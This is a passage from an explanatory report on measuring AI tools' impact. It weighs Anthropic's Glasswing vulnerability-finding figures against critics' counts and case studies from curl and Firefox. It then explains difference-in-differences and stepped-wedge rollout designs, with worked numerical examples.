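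Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those, judged 90.6% to be real, and agreed with the high or critical rating for 62.4%. Anthropic concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 such flaws, which is 62.4% of 6,202. This extrapolation is reasonable if the reviewers took the cases in no particular order, but the total is too high if they began with the most convincing ones. Reviewing 400 of the unreviewed findings, chosen at random, would show what share of the rest are high or critical, to within about five percentage points.

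The definition of "true positive" is broad as well. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes previously reported flaws and "won't fix" cases, where the bug is real but the maintainers are unlikely to repair it, perhaps because attackers couldn't normally reach that code. Anthropic says this is because it depends on the firms for this number and learns what maintainers think only later. It recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

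In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI findings straight to open-source projects that ask for them. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They found 85 that met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 that were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one that was wrong. By the dashboard's definition, 96 of the 97 (99%) would be true positives, but 88% gave a maintainer something new.

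### VulnCheck's count

The security company VulnCheck judged the same totals a failure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, published on 9 November 2026. Its author, Patrick Garrity, found 442 CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) that he could credit to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far that year. He knew of only two that attackers had exploited. He counted just 217 fixes, against 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

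KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's, found that the individual numbers were right but that VulnCheck had misread some of them. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, where most entries stay sealed until their disclosure dates, and they are part of the 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a repair. Garrity (2026) had pointed out the gap two months earlier in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. He suspected careless bookkeeping, and he may be right. But the trend depends heavily on which source is used. Between September and November the ledger gained 15 fixes, the number VulnCheck stressed, while the dashboard gained 208.

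VulnCheck also misunderstood the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger. Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of its own findings, and marks it as withdrawn when the issue was already known. Garrity had warned in September that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic held them back, and he took the jump in duplicates as proof. But the duplicates show that Claude often reported the same bug twice and that Anthropic often noticed only later. They make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, so the 37,966 candidates probably contain many repeats too. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding duplicates among the flaws it had reported.

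Garrity's figure of two exploited flaws in 442 is correct but hard to interpret. He presents it as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but we would expect the same low number if the flaws were dangerous and were patched before any attacker noticed them, which is the programme's aim. To distinguish these explanations, we would need the exploitation rate for similar flaws that other people found.

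Some of his criticism is still valid. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Part of that gap is probably a selection effect, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe. If you pick cases because one judge scored them high, a second judge will usually score them lower, even if the first judge is unbiased on average. But selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points, and Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can overstate severity.

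VulnCheck, Anthropic and KIberblick all have reasons to prefer one denominator over another. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Garrity's September post ends with an invitation to try its products. Anthropic sells the model. KIberblick runs a small AI scanning service and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, each of which it checked before reporting. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, asked Anthropic about VulnCheck's criticism but had received no answer by publication.

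### Fixes that outsiders cannot count

The counts of 217 and 629 exclude flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic said in May that the partners had together found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave only totals and a few examples because publishing the details would put users at risk until they had updated their software. KIberblick notes that a flaw Microsoft or Cisco finds and patches without disclosing it never appears in the ledger.

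The public CVE catalogue can undercount fixes even when a company is open about them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the browser's developers group internally found bugs under shared CVE records. In Firefox 150, three such records covered 316 bugs.

The real number of fixes is larger than any public count, and outsiders can't say by how much. They shouldn't simply add the ten thousand, because the partners made that count themselves, and nobody has published how many of the flaws they have repaired or how many they would have found with their usual tools.

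### curl and Firefox

Two projects have published enough detail to show what the totals leave out. The first is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May its developers received a Mythos report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. After hours of checking, they agreed with one and rated it low in severity. Of the rest, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes.

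This result was small partly because other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those tools. But the first tools to search a program find the easiest bugs, so later tools look worse. A fair test would give each tool the same copy of curl from before those fixes.

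The story changed in the autumn. In September someone at Anthropic using OSS Scanner found a flaw that the developers rated high, only the third to get that rating since 2021. They confirmed it within hours and shortened their release cycle by two weeks to get the fix out, though they thought a successful attack was unlikely in practice. Then, on 5 November, the scanner sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on Stenberg's blog, gives the verdicts:

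| Verdict of curl's developers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but no vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision is 91% if every real problem counts, close to Anthropic's 94.2%, but 11% if only vulnerabilities count. In this batch, 80% of the reports described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl earlier in 2026, so the scanner mislabeled bugs as vulnerabilities unusually often. The developers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% is somewhat lower than it would have been under the old standard.

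Giving a scanner the project's threat model, which describes the attackers and inputs the project tries to defend against, can prevent some false positives. Without it, the scanner will report things the developers accepted long ago. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans with a newer model, Mythos 5, that started from each project's threat model and produced few false positives.

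The Firefox results look much better. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic spent two weeks searching the browser with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Those 14 are almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in 2025. But the 22 came from 112 reports, so only about 20% of the reports were vulnerabilities, not far from curl's 11%. Mozilla had asked for all the findings in bulk, without the usual checking, so the low share is not surprising.

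Mozilla and the curl developers rate severity differently, so 14 high-severity flaws in Firefox and one low-severity flaw in curl aren't directly comparable. Mozilla calls a bug high-severity if it causes one of several worrying kinds of crash, and usually doesn't test whether an attacker could use it. The curl developers, by contrast, increasingly ask whether a problem could affect anyone in practice. An attacker would usually need to combine several high-severity Firefox bugs. When Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude to turn the Firefox bugs into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test version with some of the browser's protections removed.

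Firefox comes closer to a counterfactual than most cases, because Mozilla counts its fixes by source. Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Of these 423, 271 were bugs in Firefox 150 that Mythos had found, and 41 came from outside reporters. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, roughly a third of them with Mythos, a third with other AI models, and a third with other techniques such as fuzzing. So about 310 of the month's fixes came from Mythos. Perhaps 40 came from Mozilla's older methods, more than those methods usually produced in a month in 2025.

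Anthropic highlights that the 271 bugs are more than ten times the number found with Opus 4.6. In the meantime, Mozilla had built its own search system and run it on many machines at once, and over 100 people had contributed code to the effort. The increase therefore reflects the new model, the new system and the extra effort together.

### Would somebody else have found it?

Each of these counts rests on the assumption that the flaws would have stayed hidden without the AI. Whether they would have depends on rediscovery, which is when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else has already found.

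Two studies from 2017 give the usual estimates of how often a software flaw is found independently by someone else. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and other software, and estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret to use in break-ins, and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such a collection in a year. If those rates stay constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within five years is 56% at 15% a year and 25% at 5.7%.

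The studies' rates differ partly because they were calculated from different sets of flaws. Herr and his colleagues looked at flaws that people had reported to software makers, which are probably easier to find than average. The RAND flaws came from one group of specialists, who may have kept the ones they expected to last. The security journalist Hanno Böck thought the RAND data too weak to support any general conclusion because the sample was small, came from a source with a stake in the trade, and was never published for others to check. His objection is a good reason not to treat 5.7% as a universal rate, though it doesn't show whether the true rate is higher or lower.

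Both rates predate AI tools that can search a large program in hours. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Suppose that ten teams search a program each year and that each has a 2% chance of finding a given flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is

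1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

If AI raises the number of teams to 200, the chance becomes 98%. But the teams aren't independent. Many of them use the same few models, so nearly every team will find a flaw that one model can detect, while a flaw that the models miss may stay hidden for years. An average rediscovery rate would be too low for the first group of flaws and too high for the second.

A flaw found by AI is by definition in the first group, the kind that another person with a similar model would have found soon. curl's developers say the same of their 45 reports. All of the hundreds of vulnerability reports they had received in recent months involved AI. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, but he doesn't give a total, so we can't calculate a rate. On the other hand, some of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla chose to publish were 15 or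 20 years old and had survived years of testing by other methods. Without AI they would probably have lasted longer. For most recent findings, then, Anthropic likely contributed a head start of weeks or months on other people with similar models.

### Would an attacker have used it?

A head start is worth something only if attackers are among the people who would have found the flaw. Eric Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, made the best-known case for doubting this. If nobody finds a flaw, it does no harm. If a defender finds it and publishes a fix, attackers learn about it from the fix and can go after everyone who is slow to update. So finding a flaw helps only when

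b × S > D

where b is the chance that attackers would have found it on their own, S is the harm they would then have done in secret, and D is the harm done after publication to people who haven't updated. Rescorla also looked for signs that finding flaws was using up the supply, so that programs became safer as they aged. He found no clear evidence of it in the data he had. If a program has thousands of flaws left, removing ten barely makes an attacker's search harder.

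Rediscovery rates are in the single digits, so b is small and the argument is strong. The curl project ran a kind of test in July 2026, when its exhausted maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. They saw no major incident, but one month is short, and the harm S is secret, so nobody would have noticed it yet.

Soodeh Atefi and colleagues (2023) estimated how hard flaws were to rediscover in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome. They concluded that finding and patching flaws hinders attackers. They also found that attackers tend to exploit different types of flaw from those that outside researchers and the companies' own teams report. The rate at which defenders rediscover flaws therefore overstates b, and a defender who wants to prevent attacks should look for the types attackers use, even if other types would produce a larger count.

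AI raises both sides of Rescorla's inequality. Attackers can use the same models, so b goes up, and anyone can ask a model what a new fix repaired, so D goes up too. Curl's developers describe an "army" of researchers who respond to each new set of fixes by using AI to look for similar mistakes nearby. Those researchers report what they find, but attackers can search the same way. So AI makes it more important to find flaws, and much more important for users to install repairs quickly.

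### Patches and who writes them

Anthropic said in May that a high or critical flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, which were 75 of the 530 reported at the time. Slower patches were still unfinished, so the true average was almost certainly longer. Users also still have to install a patch after its release.

Patching speed depends a lot on who owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a separate scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly because they were repairing their own software. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 over several months, and some had asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

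Ben Asher and colleagues say that a good AI-written patch has to remove the flaw and preserve everything else the program is meant to do. They built tools that check both by trying the original trigger again and running the program's existing tests. They caution that passing these checks doesn't guarantee a patch is good enough to accept. A patch can block the one input that caused the crash but leave the underlying mistake in place, and a program's tests cover only what its developers thought to test.

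The curl batch is a small independent sample. Several of the 45 reports came with a proposed patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often the developers had to study a long report and write the fix themselves. When the developers published their results, eleven of the reported bugs were still unresolved. The one report that was completely wrong recommended replacing curl's correct method with an inferior one, which would have created the vulnerability it warned about. One bad patch in 45 reports is a low rate, but it matters if a maintainer with a hundred reports starts accepting patches without reading them.

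A count of patches should be reported with the share that needed rewriting and the share that had to be fixed again later. Glasswing's dashboard gives neither, and the flaws it counts as "patched" may have been fixed by Claude, a maintainer, or both.

### From patches to attacks prevented

The formula used for the bank's blocked payments also works here, with the 629 patched flaws as N. It is easier to follow for software flaws if we split the other factors into steps. Apart from the starting number and the rediscovery rate, which is the lower end of the range from Herr and his colleagues, the figures are guesses:

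| Step | Assumption | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| Patched flaws | | 629 |
| Someone else would have found the flaw within three years | 39% (15% a year) | 243 |
| The first of them would have been an attacker | 10% | 24 |
| The attacker would have used it | 50% | 12 |
| Users installed the patch in time | 70% | 8.5 |
| The attacker had no other flaw that would do | 50% | 4.2 |

On these assumptions, about four of the 37,966 candidates are flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. The estimate falls to 1.8 at RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year and rises to 9.6 if AI has pushed that rate to 50% a year. The guess that one first finder in ten is an attacker matters just as much, because the estimate is proportional to it.

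The total should also be reduced by Rescorla's D, the harm from publishing. Suppose that attackers learned of both exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list from the published fixes. Two out of 442 is 0.45%. At that rate, publishing would lead attackers to exploit about 2.8 of the 629 flaws, leaving a net gain of 1.4. This assumption is pessimistic, because the attackers may have found one or both flaws on their own.

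Preventing even a few attacks may still be worth a great deal. Exploited flaws range from a nuisance on a single website to break-ins at thousands of organisations, and an average over 629 flaws of every severity hides this. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. If attackers had been likely to find that flaw, patching it could have prevented more harm than patching all the others. A better estimate would run the steps separately for the few dozen patched flaws that are both serious and in widely used software. The guess about attackers would then rest on what is known of each program, and the hundreds of minor bugs that make the total look large would have little effect on the result.

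## How a staggered rollout measures a tool's effect

The estimate that Glasswing's 629 patches prevented about four attacks depended mostly on guesses about what would have happened without them. An organisation that installs a tool in many places can often replace such guesses with measurements, because the places still waiting for the tool show roughly what happens without it.

The invented benefits agency, which turned on its fraud detector in ten of its twenty offices, could do this. It first needs an outcome it can measure the same way in every office. The number of frauds caught won't work, because offices with a detector will find more fraud even if they wrongly pay out just as much money. Suppose instead that every quarter auditors check a random sample of claims, flagged or not, in all twenty offices and estimate how much money each office wrongly paid per claim.

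### Before and after

The simplest design compares the ten offices with their own past. Suppose they lost $40, $36, $32 and $28 per claim in the four quarters before the detector arrived, and $26, $24, $22 and $20 in the four quarters after. The average fell from $34 to $23. With 100,000 claims a year, the agency can announce savings of $1.1 million.

But losses were already falling by $4 a quarter. If they had kept falling at that rate, they would have been $24, $20, $16 and $12, an average of $18. The offices with the detector lost $5 more per claim than they would have on that trend, perhaps because false alarms kept staff from their usual checks. Wilder and Zhou chart an invented deployment in which outcomes likewise improve after the launch even though the effect is negative.

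Extending the old trend to get the counterfactual is called an interrupted time series. It is better than a plain before-and-after comparison, but it assumes the trend would have continued without the tool. A fall of $4 a quarter would have brought losses to zero within seven quarters. No agency achieves that, so the trend had to flatten at some point. The mix of claims can also change. If a recession brings in thousands of honest claimants, the loss per claim falls even though the agency is no better at stopping fraud. Wilder and Zhou therefore want anyone who reports such a comparison to publish at least the earlier trend and any change in the population.

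### Adding a comparison group

The ten offices without the detector can show whether the trend flattened. Suppose their average loss per claim fell from $38 to $25, a drop of $13, while the average in the detector offices fell by $11. The detector then appears to have raised losses by $2 per claim, since −11 − (−13) = +2. Extending the trend had given an estimate of $5, which was too high because improvement was slowing everywhere.

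This method is called difference-in-differences. As Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, write it, with small changes of notation, the effect on the treated is

ATT = E[Y_after − Y_before | D = 1] − E[Y_after − Y_before | D = 0]

where D = 1 marks the offices that got the detector. The two groups don't have to start at the same level, since the subtraction removes the gap between $34 and $38. They do have to satisfy the parallel-trends assumption, which says that without the tool both would have changed by the same amount:

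E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | D = 1] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | D = 0]

Nobody can observe the left side, because the detector was on in those offices. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call the assumption "fundamentally untestable". Analysts can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the detector arrived, and the result makes the assumption more or less believable.

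Such checks sometimes fail. In the same paper, the two economists studied American states that raised their minimum wages at different dates between 2001 and 2007. A simple comparison suggested that the increases reduced teenage employment, but employment trends had already differed between the groups. Adjusting for observed differences between places made the estimated effect slightly smaller, and the groups still failed the check, so the economists told readers to interpret the results with care.

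For an AI tool, the most likely source of error is the choice of who goes first. If the agency gave the detector to the offices that had just had an unusually bad year for fraud, their losses would probably have fallen anyway, and the estimate would include that drop in the detector's effect. The assumption allows the agency to start with the offices where it expects the detector to help most, but the estimate will then be valid for those offices and too optimistic for the rest.

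### Drawing the order at random

Most organisations can't install a tool everywhere on the same day, so they use a staggered rollout, introducing it to different groups on different dates. If they draw lots to decide the order of the groups, the rollout becomes a stepped-wedge trial. Every group starts without the tool, and in the standard version every group has it by the end.

The usual analysis is a regression named after the researchers Hussey and Hughes, which *Inclusion of unexposed clusters improves the precision of fixed effects analysis* describes. For claim k in office i and period j, it can be written as

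Y_ijk = α_i + β_j + δX_ij + ε_ijk

The office effect α_i accounts for differences in losses between offices, and the period effect β_j accounts for changes over time that all offices share. X_ij is 1 if the office has the detector in that period and 0 if it doesn't, δ is the effect of the detector, and ε_ijk is the remaining variation. Analysts usually treat the office effects as random draws from a common distribution. Claims from the same office are then correlated, and the intraclass correlation measures how strongly.

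The period effect matters because the number of offices with the tool grows over the study, so calendar time and the tool are tangled together. In the following rollout the detector does nothing at all, and losses fall by $4 a quarter in every group:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $40 | $36 (on) | $32 (on) | $28 (on) |
| Group B | $40 | $36 | $32 (on) | $28 (on) |
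| Group C | $40 | $36 | $32 | $28 (on) |

The average is $30.67 across the six cells with the detector on and $37.33 across the six with it off. An analyst who doesn't account for the quarter will report that the detector saves $6.67 per claim. Comparing groups within the same quarter gives the right answer, which is zero. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, warned that a significant number of published trials had failed to adjust for time.

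### When the simple regression goes wrong

Even with group and period effects, the regression can fail badly if the tool's effect changes with time. Suppose that the outcome is the number of staff hours saved per week, and that without the tool it would be zero everywhere. Staff save two hours in their first period with the tool, and six in their second, once they have learned to use it. One group starts in period 2 and the other in period 3:

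| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Late group | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In period 2 the early group improves by 2 while the late group, still without the tool, stays at zero. The estimated effect is +2, which is correct. In period 3 the late group starts using the tool, and the regression uses the early group as its comparison because the early group's status doesn't change. The late group improves by 2 and the early group by 4, so the estimate is 2 − 4 = −2, although the true effect on the late group is +2. The early group's extra improvement comes from the tool, but the calculation treats it as a general trend that the late group failed to match.

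The regression gives these two comparisons equal weight here, so its estimate of δ is (2 − 2) / 2 = 0, even though the real effects in the table are all positive and average 3.3 hours.

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the regression's estimate is always a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data. Analysts can therefore list the comparisons and see how much weight goes to those that use an already treated group as the control. He concluded that the estimate is causal only if trends are parallel and the effect is constant over time. In this example, if the tool had saved two hours in every period after adoption, the early group's values would have been 0, 2 and 2, and both comparisons and the regression would have given +2.

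The answer can also be written as a weighted sum of the three true effects, with a weight of 1 on the early group's first effect, ½ on the late group's effect and −½ on the early group's second effect:

2 + ½ × 2 − ½ × 6 = 0

Because of the negative weight, the regression's estimate falls as the early group gets better with practice. If the early group had saved ten hours in period 3, the estimate would have been −2.

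Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid this, in a method they published in its final form in 2021, by never using a treated group as a comparison. They estimate a separate effect for each group g in each period t, written ATT(g,t), by comparing the group's change since the period just before it started with the change in groups that don't yet have the tool:

ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | group g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | not yet treated]

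For the early group in period 2 this gives 2 − 0 = 2. In period 3 nobody is without the tool, so neither the early group's 6 nor the late group's 2 can be estimated. No formula can overcome this limit, because it comes from the rollout itself. If a third group had gone without the tool throughout and stayed at 0, 0, 0, the method would recover both effects. An agency should therefore keep at least one group waiting until the end of the period it wants to measure. *Inclusion of unexposed clusters improves the precision of fixed effects analysis* found that including groups that never get the tool also makes some other analyses of stepped-wedge trials more precise.

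If the third group exists, there are several reasonable ways to average the separate effects into one number. When only one figure can be reported, Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend averaging each group's effects over time, then averaging across groups, weighted by size. Here that gives 4 for the early group, 2 for the late one, and 3 overall if the two groups are the same size.

Averaging a tool's effect by length of use can mislead when the groups differ. Suppose the tool saves the early group ten hours at first and eight later, while the late group saves two hours in the only period when it has the tool. The average saving is six hours in the first period of use and eight in the second, because only the early group has had a second period. The tool seems to be improving even though the early group's savings fell. To avoid this, Callaway and Sant'Anna suggest averaging over the same groups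 at every length of use.

Researchers who study AI tools have begun to use these methods. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies both the simple regression and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor at different dates.

Randomizing the order doesn't remove the problem, because swapping the two groups in the first table gives the same wrong answer. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) warns that assuming an immediate effect can cause serious errors. It recommends models that let the effect vary with how long a group has had the tool, unless there is compelling evidence that the effect is immediate. Such evidence is rare for AI tools, because people have to learn when to trust them.

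### Access and use

The agency decides which offices get the detector, but staff decide whether to act on its alarms. The effect of access is the difference that having the detector available makes to everyone in an office, including those who ignore it. Medical researchers call an analysis of this effect "intention to treat". The effect of use is the difference the detector makes to people who use it because they have access.

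Comparing users with non-users can overstate a tool's effect, because the users may already have been more productive. *AI Revolution, Meet the Credibility Revolution*, a blog post by a co-founder of Workhelix, a firm that sells analysis of tools' effects, describes a retailer that offered its software engineers an AI coding assistant. The post reports that engineers who used it completed over 40% more work than those who didn't, but they had also been more productive before it arrived. Workhelix estimated the assistant's own effect at about 12%. The post doesn't explain the method behind that estimate, and Workhelix has an interest in showing that simple comparisons mislead, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

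If the organisation assigned access at random, there is a better way to estimate the effect of use:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share using with access − share using without)

A hospital trial that did not involve AI shows what can go wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance*, reanalysed a stepped-wedge trial of about 24,000 seriously ill patients aged 65 or older at 11 hospitals. Once a hospital switched over, its patients had a default order for palliative care, which focuses on quality of life. Clinicians could cancel the order. The default raised the share of patients who got a consultation from 16.6% to 43.9%.

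The original analysis of access found that hospital stays were about 0.5% shorter, with a confidence interval from 3.4% shorter to 2.6% longer, so there was no clear effect. The original analysis of use found that stays were about 9% shorter, a statistically significant difference. These conclusions are inconsistent, because the effect of use is the effect of access divided by the rise in use, so if access had no effect, neither did use. Dividing the access estimate by the 27-point rise in consultations gives roughly 2%. Zhang and colleagues built a test in which the analysis of use can find an effect only if the analysis of access does. Their new estimates were larger than the original ones, but none were statistically significant.

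The division also assumes that access changes the outcome only through use. If news of the detector deters fraudsters while staff ignore its alarms, the formula will wrongly count those savings as an effect of use. An agency deciding whether to buy the detector can skip the division, because it is buying access. The effect of use matters more to a manager deciding whether to train staff or replace the tool.

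### Spillovers and learning

A comparison group is useful only if the tool doesn't affect it. Suppose the detector cuts losses by $2 per claim in its ten offices, but half of that fraud moves to the other ten, raising losses there by $1 per claim. Difference-in-differences gives −2 − (+1) = −$3 per claim, three times the real net saving of $1 for each claim in the detector offices. The comparison can also understate the benefit if staff tell colleagues in other offices which tricks the detector has exposed, because losses there will fall too.

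To reduce spillovers, the agency could assign start dates by lot to whole regions, so that a fraudster has to travel further to reach an office without the tool. It could also check whether losses in waiting offices rise when a neighbouring office starts using the tool. Spillovers are harder to limit with software, since an attacker blocked at one company can try another in seconds. People may also change their behaviour before the tool arrives, for example by postponing difficult cases until the detector can help. Analysts can leave out the weeks around each start date if they decide in advance to do so.

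The tool's effect on the people using it can also change. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions and found that only 51 dealt with people adapting to the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects. Suppose a claims officer gets 80 decisions in 100 right if she has never had the detector, 84 on her first day with it, 82 after a year of using it, and 77 if the agency then takes it away.

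- The immediate effect is +4, the gain on first use.
- The habituation effect is −2, the change caused by repeated use. She may have begun to accept every alarm, or to ignore them.
- The global effect is +2, the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Most trials implicitly try to estimate this one.
- The skilling effect is −3, the gap between an officer who has lost the tool and one who never had it. A negative number means that she has lost some of her own skill.

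An ordinary stepped-wedge trial can't measure the skilling effect, because nobody loses the tool. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, some get it at staggered dates, and some start with it and lose it at staggered dates. With five periods, this design has ten schedules. Comparing people on different schedules in the same period gives all four effects.

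A staggered rollout gives a noisier estimate of the global effect than a trial in which each person always or never has the tool, because fewer people keep an unbroken record with or without it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that researchers with few participants may prefer the always-or-never trial. They also compared their design with randomly deciding, for each decision, whether a person has the tool. This method is common and gives plenty of data, but it is biased when people adapt, because everyone carries habits from the cases where they have the tool into the rest. Their mathematics covers algorithms that stay the same and give a single recommendation. Many chatbots change over time and don't give a single recommendation, though people can adapt to them in the same ways.

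### Few offices and rare harms

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In a staggered rollout, power depends on the number of groups as well as the number of people, and there are often few groups. *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset* (Chen, 2026) cites a review of 160 stepped-wedge trials in which the median trial had 11 groups. Another 61 trials from the same period had between two and six groups.

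With so few groups, analysts often compare the actual result with those that every other possible order would have given. If three offices draw lots for three fixed dates, there are only six orders, so even the most striking result has at least a 1 in 6 chance of arising by luck, which is too high to meet the usual 5% threshold. Four offices have 24 possible orders, which is just enough. If each of three offices instead draws its date independently from ten possible weeks, there are 1,000 combinations. Chen shows that statistical power depends far more on the number of possible start dates than on the number of periods observed, so an agency with few offices gains more from widening the range of dates than from collecting years of extra data.

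Rare harms are harder still. Suppose that one claimant in 10,000 loses their home after the agency wrongly stops a payment, and that the agency wants to know whether the detector doubles this rate. The standard formula for the number of claims in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the rate without the detector and p₁ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.0002, the study needs about 235,000 claims in each group. The ten detector offices handle 100,000 claims a year, so the study would take two years and four months. In that time, a detector this harmful would have caused about 23 extra families to lose their homes.

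After one year, the chance of detecting the doubling would be only about 45%. A finding of "no significant difference" would have a probability of 55% if the detector doubled the harm and 95% if it had no effect, a likelihood ratio of 0.58. After that finding, a reader who had thought a doubling as likely as no effect should still put the chance of a doubling at about 37%.

These figures are optimistic because the formula treats claims as independent, but claims in one office share staff and habits. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per office and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With 10,000 claims per office, a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the required n, and the agency would need nearly 50 offices on each side for a year. A staggered rollout can recover some of the lost precision because it partly compares each office with itself before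 and after it gets the tool.

A large harm is much easier to detect. If the detector made the loss of a home ten times as common, about 11,000 claims in each group, or six weeks' work, would be enough to detect it. The agency could also measure something more frequent, such as wrongly stopped payments. If those normally affect 5 claims in 10,000, detecting a doubling takes about 47,000 claims in each group, or less than six months' work. Wilder and Zhou accept such substitute measures if researchers explain how they relate to people's welfare. The link is fairly strong here because a claimant has to lose the payment before losing the home, but some wrongly stopped payments do far more damage than others.

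Wilder and Zhou also want researchers to register the outcomes and the analysis publicly before the data come in. An analyst who tests twenty unrelated outcomes of a useless tool at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Publishing only the apparent effects would introduce a selection effect, even if the trial was sound.

### Designing the study after the rollout

Many organisations have already introduced a tool at different dates without drawing lots. Researchers can still study these rollouts, and Lu, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials to Evaluate Health Policies and Interventions*, propose a way to do it more carefully. The researcher first describes the stepped-wedge trial that they would have run if they could, and then states how the real data match or depart from it. There are eight items to settle:

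- who is eligible
- what counts as having the intervention
- how the start dates came about
- the period of follow-up
- the outcomes
- the effect to be estimated
- the assumptions
- the analysis

Earlier proposals measured time from each group's adoption date. Lu and colleagues use calendar dates for all groups, which makes it easier to see changes that affect them all at once. That should suit AI tools, because new models, attacks and habits arrive every few months whether or not a given office has adopted the tool.

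One paper's main example is the lotteries that twenty American states ran in 2021 to encourage vaccination against Covid-19. For states in the Midwest, the calculated power to detect a plausible rise in weekly vaccinations was 78% using every state in the region. It fell to 61% using only the four best-matched comparison states, and to 38% using only the states that held lotteries, compared at different dates. A closer match reduces the risk of bias, so a researcher might accept the drop to 61%, but at 38% the study would probably miss a real effect of that size.

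The exercise can also show that a study isn't worth doing. Lu and colleagues applied it to state rules that required government employees to be vaccinated, and concluded that the data were a poor fit for the question. The rules differed in whom they covered and how strictly officials enforced them, and the vaccination rates were for all adults, including many whom the rules didn't cover. A comparison of hospitals that "adopted AI" would probably have similar problems, because each hospital may have a different version of the tool, alarm threshold and policy on who must respond.

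Describing an ideal trial does not make the real start dates random. Lu and colleagues say that untestable assumptions remain a fundamental threat to observational studies, and that researchers can't use their framework to determine how well they have dealt with that threat.

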